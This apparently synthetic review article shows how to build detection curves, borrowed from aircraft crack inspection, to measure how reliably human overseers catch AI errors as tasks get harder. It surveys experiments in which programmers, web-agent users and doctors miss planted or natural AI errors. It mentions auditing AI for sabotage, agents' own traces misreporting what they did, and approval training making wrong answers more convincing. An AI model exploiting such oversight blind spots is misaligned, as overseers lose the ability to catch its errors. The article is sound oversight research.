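# Measuring how reliably people catch AI errors as tasks get harder

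## What a detection curve is and where it comes from

A detection curve plots how often people find an error against how hard the error is to find. Aircraft engineers have drawn such curves since the early 1970s to show how the chance that an inspector finds a crack varies with the crack's size. These are usually called probability-of-detection (POD) curves. The same method can be applied to overseers, the people who check an AI system's output and decide whether to accept it.

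An overseer who reviews an AI agent's code reads each change, runs the tests, and approves it or sends it back. After a year, the reviewer's employer can count the changes that were sent back, but not the faulty ones that were approved, because nobody has a record of faults that went unnoticed. So the employer does not know what share of the faults the reviewer catches, or how quickly that share drops as the code gets harder.

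An experimenter can get around this problem by planting the faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did so with 36 programmers, who each worked through six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect: it passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The programmers found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall figure therefore greatly overstates their reliability on some tasks and understates it on others. Because the tasks were not placed on a scale of difficulty, the results are little help in predicting how programmers would do on a new one.

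### How aircraft inspection met the same problem

Metal under repeated load develops cracks that grow, and aircraft designers do not assume they can prevent this. *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Matzkanin and Yolken, 2001) describes their usual approach, damage tolerance. The report came from NTIAC, the US defence department's information centre for nondestructive testing, which means examining a part without damaging it. Under damage tolerance, the designer assumes that every critical location already has a flaw of a certain size, and calculates that a flaw of that size will not grow large enough to cause a failure in service. The calculation holds only if inspectors find and remove every larger flaw before the part enters or returns to service.

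Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crack in a wing fitting becomes critical at 20 mm, and that a 3 mm crack takes 8,000 flights to grow to that size. If 3 mm is the largest crack that inspectors are likely to miss, inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them another look, at a bigger crack, well before the fitting fails. But if they sometimes miss an 8 mm crack, which takes only 2,000 flights to reach 20 mm, that crack can become critical before the next inspection. The smallest crack that anyone has ever found doesn't affect this calculation, because an inspector who once found a half-millimetre crack may still miss an 8 mm one on another day.

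The US Department of Defense's guidance handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which engineers usually cite as MIL-HDBK-1823A, states that a trial should establish "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest one it can detect.

Rummel and Rathke, in *Flaw Detection Reliability Assessment and Analysis*, describe a shift of emphasis from the smallest flaw an inspection method detects, which matters when choosing a method, to the largest flaw it misses, which matters when measuring its reliability. Rummel and coworkers introduced the detection curve in 1971. They inspected a large number of specimens with flaws of many sizes and recorded which flaws the inspection found. They then ordered the flaws from largest to smallest, divided them into groups of 60 observations, and plotted the share found in each group at the group's largest flaw size.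 Plotting at the largest size is conservative because the smaller flaws in a group lower its share. Statisticians later replaced the groups with smooth fitted curves, and by 1997 an NTIAC reference book held 423 of them. The method is still current, and *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) sets out how NASA should plan and analyse such studies.

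The mathematics behind detection curves is older than their use in inspecting aircraft for cracks. During the Second World War, analysts developed a theory to predict how well radar operators would pick out aircraft from noise. Matzkanin and Yolken point out that a crack inspector faces much the same task.

### The terms, and the shape of the curve

When an output contains an error and the overseer reports it, that is a hit. When the overseer lets the error through, that is a miss. A false alarm is a report of an error in an output that has none. From these counts come two rates:

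- detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (all outputs without an error)

Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain an error. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs and 40 are faulty, prevalence is 20%. Suppose the reviewer reports 28 of the 40 faulty outputs and 16 of the 160 sound ones. The detection rate is then 28 ÷ 40, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. A reviewer who reported every output would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In aircraft work, *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between two inspection methods only when they have the same false-alarm rate.

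A perfect inspection would find every dangerous crack and report no harmless ones, so its detection curve would be a step. Real curves are shaped like a stretched S. The detection rate is near zero for the tiniest cracks, climbs through a middle range and levels off near 100%. The climb is gradual because detection depends on more than a crack's size. Two cracks of equal length can differ in how tightly their faces press together or in how rough the surrounding metal is, and an inspector does better on some days than on others.

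Engineers usually summarize the curve with two numbers. The first, a90, is the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time. A trial can only estimate a90 from a limited number of cracks, so engineers also report a90/95, the 95% upper confidence bound on a90. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the best estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, while a90/95 is larger than the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments.

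Xia and colleagues give a small example with 40 cracks at bolt holes. The inspection used an eddy-current probe, a coil that induces currents in the metal and registers how a crack disturbs them. They estimated a90 as a crack length of 0.033 and a90/95 as 0.042, which is the length a cautious engineer would plan around. They explain that with 160 cracks the a90 estimate would hardly move, but the distance between it and its confidence bound would shrink by about half, which would put a90/95 near 0.038. The S-shaped curve would keep its slope, because more data makes the curve's position more certain but doesn't make the cracks or the inspection more uniform.

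For cracks of size a90/95 or larger, the detection rate is at least 90%, as established by a method that gets this right 95% of the time. Xia and colleagues also describe a90/95 as the largest crack that an inspection might miss. This common shorthand is imprecise, because inspectors still miss one in ten cracks of size exactly a90 and a few larger ones.

A trial can collect hit/miss data or signal-response data. Hit/miss data record only whether the inspector found each flaw. Signal-response data record the strength of the inspection's response to each flaw, such as the voltage from the eddy-current probe, and the analyst then sets a decision threshold above which a response counts as a find. The standards body ASTM has a separate standard for each kind of data. In AI oversight, a reviewer who either flags a fault or approves the code produces hit/miss data, while one who rates each change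 from 0 to 100 for suspicion produces signal-response data. Ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and they let the experimenter see how hits and false alarms would change if the reviewer were slightly more or less suspicious.

### Turning the curve round for AI errors

The same method can be applied to AI oversight, with AI outputs in place of metal parts, errors in place of cracks and overseers in place of inspectors. It tests the whole oversight system, which includes the overseer and the tools, time, instructions and incentives they work with. Rummel and Rathke likewise insisted that a curve for metal inspection belongs to one inspection process in one application. These conditions can greatly affect how many errors are caught. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries with planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in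 the company accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The drafts were of the same kind throughout, so a catch rate for this reviewer is meaningless without the number of lookups.

Crack size needs a replacement too, and here the direction flips. A large crack is easy to find, so a detection curve for cracks rises from left to right. A high difficulty makes an error hard to find, so a detection curve for AI errors falls from left to right. (One could restore the old direction by plotting ease instead of difficulty, but the question people ask is what happens as tasks get harder.)

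If h is the difficulty of a task, h50 is the difficulty at which overseers catch 50% of AI errors and h90 is the difficulty at which they catch 90%. The curve falls as tasks get harder, so h90 is lower than h50. Being cautious means claiming less detection ability than the best estimate suggests. For cracks that means giving a larger size, whereas for AI errors it means giving a lower difficulty, so h90/95 is the lower 95% confidence bound on h90.

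An invented example shows what goes wrong if someone copies the aircraft formula without switching from the upper bound to the lower. Let difficulty be the time a skilled programmer would need to do the task unaided. Suppose a trial puts h50 at 90 minutes and h90 at 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 33 minutes on h90. Then h90/95 is the lower bound, 12 minutes, and the company has good evidence that its reviewers catch at least nine errors in ten on tasks up to that length. Someone who used the upper bound of 33 minutes would also be vouching for the reviewers on tasks of 20 to 33 minutes, where they probably catch fewer than nine in ten.

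Time is only one possible scale, and choosing a scale is harder for AI errors than for cracks. The Department of Defense asks that a target's size be unambiguously measurable, meaning that targets with similar measurements should produce similar responses. Crack length meets that test reasonably well. It is an open question whether any measure of difficulty meets it for errors in code or legal analysis, and the rest of the method depends on having one that does.

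A large enough crack is almost impossible to overlook, so a90 nearly always exists. But people who check text or code may have a ceiling on their detection rate, even for the easiest errors, because they skim or tire. If an overseer's ceiling is 85%, the curve starts below 90% and there is no h90 to report.

### Oversight as a detection problem

A detection rate depends both on how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and on how much evidence the person wants before reporting a fault. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar and has long been used in psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight cannot reduce a system's risks unless the overseer reliably detects its errors, and they count unfair outputs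 as errors along with inaccurate ones. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score hits and misses for unfair outputs.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built the idea into a wider framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar. They treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task that can fail at several points. The overseer may lack the relevant information, fail to notice it, or misread it. They also describe error detection as one kind of oversight, more demanding for people than taking over when the AI system breaks down, but less demanding than working with the system so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A detection curve therefore measures only one part of oversight. It doesn't show whether an overseer who has spotted an error has the authority, or the will, to stop it.

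In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for experiments on "systematic human error", by which it means the mistakes that human judges feed into the training of AI models when they rate outputs they do not fully understand. AISI also wants researchers to study a problem that aircraft inspectors share. A person who audits an AI system for sabotage would mostly see work that is fine, and AISI wants to know how this affects attention and what could remedy it. The effect matters for interpreting a detection rate because the formula above leaves prevalence out. A reviewer who catches 70% of faults when one output in five is faulty may do much worse when it is one in five hundred.

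None of this amounts to a detection curve. Signal detection theory describes how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones in a given set, and its standard graph plots hits against false alarms. The Department of Defense lists the graph's inability to account for target size as a deficiency. Proposals for workplace practice have the same gap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), for instance, recommends periodically measuring what share of planted faults a reviewer catches without help. That would be better than not knowing, but it yields a single number, with no indication of the difficulty at which it no longer holds.

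As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits a full detection curve, with a confidence bound, to people checking the work of AI. The closest result is three points on such a curve from *EduPanel* (2026), which tested experts reviewing an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. The experimenters altered some of the scores, and the experts said how far they agreed with them. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test included no errors large enough for experts to catch 90% of them, and there may be no such size. The results also show how detection varies with the size of the mistake on a fixed task, not with the difficulty of the task.

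*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) showed about 200 people per algorithm pairs of faces that face-recognition software had matched. Their ability to spot the software's false matches declined between the settings tested. The paper plots hits against false alarms at each setting, without a continuous scale of difficulty. The evidence on machine checkers is fuller. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in real scientific papers, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning, and had AI systems review them. Almost every system caught more errors as they went from subtle to blatant. Three of the stronger systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, and the weakest found under 5% even of the blatant ones. Errors in written work can therefore be graded finely enough for detection to follow the grade, at least when the reviewer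 is an AI system.

Radiography provides a complete human example. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, generated X-ray images of welds by computer and placed 105 simulated cracks in them. Five inspectors, two of them inexperienced, inspected the whole set twice, about a week apart. Much like people overseeing AI, they looked for faults on a screen, and the experimenters could count the faults because they had put them there. The estimates imply that inspectors find half the cracks at a depth of about 33 microns and 90% of them at about 53. The depth at which a crack became visible varied much more from crack to crack (a standard deviation of about 15 microns) than from inspector to inspector (about 4). If AI errors vary in the same way, the results of a trial with fifty reviewers and six faults would mostly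 reflect the peculiarities of those six faults.

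## How often people miss AI errors, alone and with AI help

To draw a detection curve, an experimenter should mostly plant errors that people catch some of the time. If overseers catch nearly all the errors, or nearly none, the trial gives little information about where the detection rate drops. Earlier experiments help in choosing which errors to plant. In most of those that counted misses, people caught on average between a fifth and a little over half of the AI's errors. They were often confident about work in which they had missed an error.

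### Programmers checking an agent's code

The most detailed account of how people miss errors comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026 and in which 36 programmers repaired 28 of 71 silent defects. The tasks were small functions of the sort that a gym's booking software needs. For each one, the programmer read a brief and asked a coding agent to write the function. They could then read the code, run it on examples or question the agent, and had to get a set of automatic checks to pass before handing the work in. Programmers were told that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each programmer did two tasks with a silent defect, two in which the agent's code was correct, and two in which a blatant defect made the checks fail and a comment explained the problem.

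The hardest defect to find was one wrong comparison sign in a function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. Because of the error, the function also merged classes if one began exactly when the other ended. One of 12 programmers repaired it. The easiest defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 repaired it. The repair rates on the other four tasks were 25%, 33%, 45% and 50%. These figures are rough because each task had only 11 or 12 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the hardest task runs from under 1% to 38%. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain such a wide spread in repair rates, which the experimenters' pilot sessions had not revealed. Designers who grade errors by intuition are likely to misjudge their difficulty too.

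Programmers who rated themselves as beginners repaired 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their figures could change a lot in a larger trial. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

The programmers also improved during the session, repairing 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after the experimenters showed them the results of their first three solutions. One programmer, who had failed a task without realizing it, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly after that. The first-round rate is probably the better guide to ordinary work, where nobody tells reviewers that they have just approved faulty code.

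The programmers' confidence was almost useless as a warning that a defect remained. They rated how sure they were that the finished code met every requirement, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. On the task that 11 of 12 programmers failed, average confidence was 4.08, close to the overall average of 4.13. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where programmers recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

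A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. When a silent defect came straight after a blatant one, programmers repaired it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct task came in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). These groups are very small, and the 11 tasks came from just six people. The difference barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the true rate behind the 9.1% could be as high as 41%. Across the whole experiment, programmers caught silent defects about as often before meeting a blatant one (39%) as afterwards (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 50% and 9.1% figures shouldn't be used as starting values, but the result is a good reason to vary and record the order of items in a trial.

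The experimenters also identified where attempts went wrong. In six of the 71 attempts, the programmer relied only on the automatic checks. In 23, the programmer added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In 35, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by testing the billing function with a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Programmers misread such evidence five times, and four times they recognized the defect but failed to repair it. Counting recognition instead of repair would slightly raise the detection rate, so a trial has to settle in advance which one counts as catching the error.

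Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports one for a smaller task. In that study, 86 Python programmers looked at short functions, each paired with an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. AI models had written the assertions, and half of those in the test were wrong for at least one valid input. The models had made these errors themselves; they were not inserted for the test. In one example, the function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it misses pairs of equal numbers.

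Programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Someone guessing at random would reject both at the same rate, so the programmers did better than chance, but not by much. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or not.

Some assertions came with a comment that explained them in plain English, but the comments gave no overall benefit. Flawed comments lowered accuracy compared with accurate ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The developers often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation, which may explain why some incorrect assertions looked right to them.

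### Checking what an agent did on the web

An AI agent that uses a web browser for someone leaves a trace, a log of its steps with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use these traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI.

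In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any point. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

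The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. However, each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, so differences between the tasks may explain the ranking. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach seemed reasonable.

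The third study tested a new interface that combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each checklist item to the steps that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the new interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the plain trace, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study.

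Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the whole gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which fell from two in 24 to none. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the plain trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The study is too small to estimate either the time saved or the rise in confidence precisely, but a company that measured only speed and user confidence would have concluded that its oversight had improved.

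The checklist may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote it from the trace, the agent's own account of its work, so any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Any oversight tool that relies on the agent's own report has the same weakness.

The evidence people need to catch an error is often in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most of the runs were on questions from two benchmarks, including AssistantBench, which also supplied the questions for the third Magentic-UI study. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and in 72% of runs the trace contained something that contradicted it before the run failed. No people took part, so the study doesn't measure how often people catch errors, but it suggests that an overseer's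 difficulty is often finding the relevant line in a long log.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Programmers and web users in these experiments checked work that an AI system had done for them. Doctors more often receive an AI system's opinion on a case that they can also judge for themselves. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which suggests that this does not make errors easier to catch. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Next to each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

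Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the rate fell from 81% to 25%, and for very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. Because the same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions, differences between people cannot explain the drop. But we can't tell from these figures how they would have rated the images with no suggestion, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong, so a trial that tested overseers only on correct outputs would miss its benefit.

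Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The experimenters randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians assigned to the suggestions with errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the errors caused the drop, but the scores measure reasoning across whole cases, so a designer cannot convert them into a detection rate.

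Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the expectation that people catch fewer errors as tasks get harder, but it doesn't establish how steeply detection falls or where the drop begins.

### Asking an AI system for help

People miss many errors on their own, but an AI system might help them find more. Researchers have tried letting the overseer question the system that produced the answer, and giving the overseer a critique written by another AI system.

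*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of the first kind, run at the AI company Anthropic. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the experimenters score them against the experts' answers. On exam questions from many subjects, participants scored 57% alone and 75% when chatting with the model, while the model's best score without them was 66%. On questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, whose own best score was 67%.

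These results encouraged people working on AI oversight, but they came from only four participants per task. The experimenters had excluded the best performer from each group of five because the design required the model to outperform people working alone, and those two people did better than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers don't. And the experiment measured how often participants answered correctly, not what share of the model's errors they caught. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

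*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers a less hopeful explanation of the gains, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives about 55 right. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and accepts the model's answer to the other 60, the pair gets 40 + 36 = 76 right. That is far better than either does alone and close to what Anthropic found, yet the person has not examined any of the model's arguments. The pair's advantage over the model would vanish if the model could correctly answer every question the person knew.

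Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Anthropic's data. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up with a wrong one (5.6). A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one would expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. People also ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern isn't proof. The reading task didn't show this pattern, so the gains there may have a different source.

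For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. They chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four. Participants could question the model and knew that it was usually, but not always, right.

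Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a detection rate of 38%. This rate overstates how often they exposed the error by questioning the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and another 12 resulted from slips, luck or outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's responses. Participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Overall, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the model's answer.

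Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Before the research they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, so the list did not help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. After their research, participants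 were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned $15 for every right answer.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. Their average score was also 73%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to move the scores of both strong and weak checkers towards the AI's own accuracy. A group of ten is only weak evidence, but it is reason enough for designers to record whether overseers form their own view before they see the output. Errors from a newer model may also be harder to catch than those from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

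In the best-known early work on AI-written critiques, from 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

AI critics can now review whole research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would therefore have overstated how well the critics perform.

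Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because someone has to sort them from the real errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how many to expect. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, so about one flag in six was wrong. This is a share of the flags, not a false-alarm rate. In a separate test, the same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

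All these figures are for critics working alone. An overseer who receives a critic's list still has to accept the true entries, reject the false ones and look for whatever the critic missed, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people will rely on the list. There appear to be no published trials that compare how well human referees catch errors planted in papers with and without such a critic, or that measure how often mathematicians miss known errors in AI-written proofs.

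### Which results could lie on a curve

The table lists the human results closest to a detection rate, along with what the experimenters varied. In the last two rows, a detection means a person answered correctly when the AI was wrong, and a false alarm means a person answered incorrectly when the AI was right.

| Study | Overseers and task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
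| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, code with silent defects | 39% (repaired) | Not reported | Task, skill, round, order |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers, assertions about code | 49% | 26% | Explanations |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers, answers from a web agent | 54% with either interface | 8% with the plain trace, 0% with the new interface | Interface |
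| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people recruited online, specialist questions | 38% | About 18% | Arguments for both answers, bonus |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as told in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 20%, 25% and 46% by experience | 18% to 20% | Experience, whether the suggestion was right |

These experiments compared conditions, such as two interfaces or three levels of skill, but none used a set of errors selected to cover a measured range of difficulty. Their results can show that one condition is better than another for the errors tested, but not where those errors fall on the difficulty axis of a detection curve.

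Ranking the six coding tasks by catch rate, from 75% down to 8%, doesn't show how the catch rate changes with difficulty, because the ranking uses the catch rate to define difficulty. Nobody could place a seventh task on that difficulty scale until people had tried it.

Three of the studies described earlier varied the size or severity of the error: *EduPanel*, the weld inspection trial and *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Of these, only *EduPanel* tested people checking an AI system's work.

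Some of the other experiments could yield a rough curve of accuracy against difficulty if someone measured the difficulty of their items independently. Kaufman and Murali's 26 incorrect assertions are the most promising, because about 16 programmers judged each one. They also set out to test whether features of an assertion, such as its complexity, are related to how accurately programmers judge it. Recchia and colleagues' first study is less suitable, because only about four people answered each of its 192 questions. They call for experiments that test whether oversight still works as problems get harder.

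## Choosing a scale of task difficulty

Two people who measure the same crack will get nearly the same length, but an error in an AI system's output has no length, so an experimenter needs another measure for the horizontal axis of the detection curve. That measure must meet the Department of Defense's two conditions: people can measure it unambiguously, and similar measurements produce similar responses. The handbook warns that corrosion, which has no clear edge, is a difficult case, and errors in code or legal analysis are more like corrosion than cracks.

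The requirement of similar responses is harder to meet. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, repair rates for the six silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%, even though all six were in short Python functions and the average time programmers spent on each task ranged only from 6.1 to 10.1 minutes. A scale based on time or length would place the six defects at almost the same point, and a curve fitted to them would show a single detection rate of about 39% instead of the spread.

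### Doing a task and seeing that it was done wrong

An error can be hard to see even when the task is easy to do. The hardest of the six defects to catch was in the class-merging function, which a competent programmer could write in a few minutes. The function's wrong comparison sign matters only when one class begins exactly as another ends, so a reviewer can easily miss it.

A task that is hard to do can also contain errors that are easy to catch. Building a timetable for a large school can take days, but anyone who sorts the finished timetable by teacher and hour will see a double booking in a minute. The same timetable might also assign a teacher to a subject she isn't qualified to teach, and finding that error could take an afternoon with the staff records. Because one task can contain both easy and hard errors, an experimenter should measure how hard each error is to catch as well as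 how hard the task is.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that checking an AI system's work takes little skill when a quick check exists, but otherwise takes roughly the competence needed to do the work, as with a research-level proof. If that is right, the difficulty of doing a task is a reasonable guide to the difficulty of checking it only when no quick check exists.

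### Six candidate scales

The table shows how an experimenter could measure difficulty on each scale and what that would cost. The last column matters because a company wants to apply its results to new outputs before anyone knows whether those outputs contain errors.

| Scale | How to measure it | Cost | Available for a new output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time to do the task | Time several experts doing it from scratch | Up to many hours of expert work per task | Yes |
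| Expert's time to confirm the error | Tell experts that there is an error and time how long they take to demonstrate it | Minutes to hours of expert work per error | No |
| Length or complexity of the output | Count lines, steps or branches by computer | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Disagreement among experts | Have several experts judge the output separately | Several full reviews per output | Yes |
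| Item response theory | Fit a statistical model to many people's hits and misses | Dozens of reviews or more per error | No |
| Ability gap between model and overseer | Give both the same tests and compare their scores | One round of tests per model and overseer | Yes, but it is the same for every error |

The time an expert needs to do the task is the best-developed of these scales. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used it to track AI agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, then plotted how often each AI agent succeeded against the logarithm of the human time. The timing took over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours, and they still had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks.

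Their results also show how the scale can fail. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's "human time" depends heavily on who does it. Among tasks of the same length, AI agents did worse on "messier" ones, such as those in a changing environment. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found only a loose relationship between human time and difficulty for agents. Agents found 76% of the tasks that take people over two hours hard, but also 44% of those that take under half an hour. In a 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon work's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

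The time an expert needs to confirm an error is closer to what an overseer does. But if the experimenter points to the faulty line, the measured time covers only agreeing that the line is wrong, and overseers seldom fail at that step. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers who had produced evidence of the defect usually recognized it. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. Finding the right place to look is the hard part, so experimenters should tell experts that the output contains an error but not where it is.

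A serious drawback of this scale is that people can time the confirmation of an error only once they know about it, and an output without errors has no confirmation time. To apply the curve to new work, a company would have to predict how long any errors in it would take to confirm, perhaps from earlier errors in similar tasks.

Length is easy to measure but often irrelevant. Wang and colleagues describe an agent's run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, in which only two actions changed anything outside the system: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A reviewer would have needed to check only those two. They also point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a log's length partly reflects how badly the agent did. Complexity measures for code have a similar weakness. The class-merging function has the same number of lines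 and branches whether its comparison sign is right or wrong.

Disagreement among experts is an unreliable measure of difficulty because it doesn't rise steadily as errors get harder to catch. If experts catch an error 90% of the time, two of them chosen at random will disagree about it 18% of the time, the same rate as for an error they catch only 10% of the time. If nobody notices an error, the experts all agree. Disagreement can also mean that the requirements were unclear. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked.

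Item response theory, which exam designers use to put questions and candidates on a common scale, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the standard model. Applied to oversight, it gives the chance that an overseer of ability θ catches an error of difficulty b:

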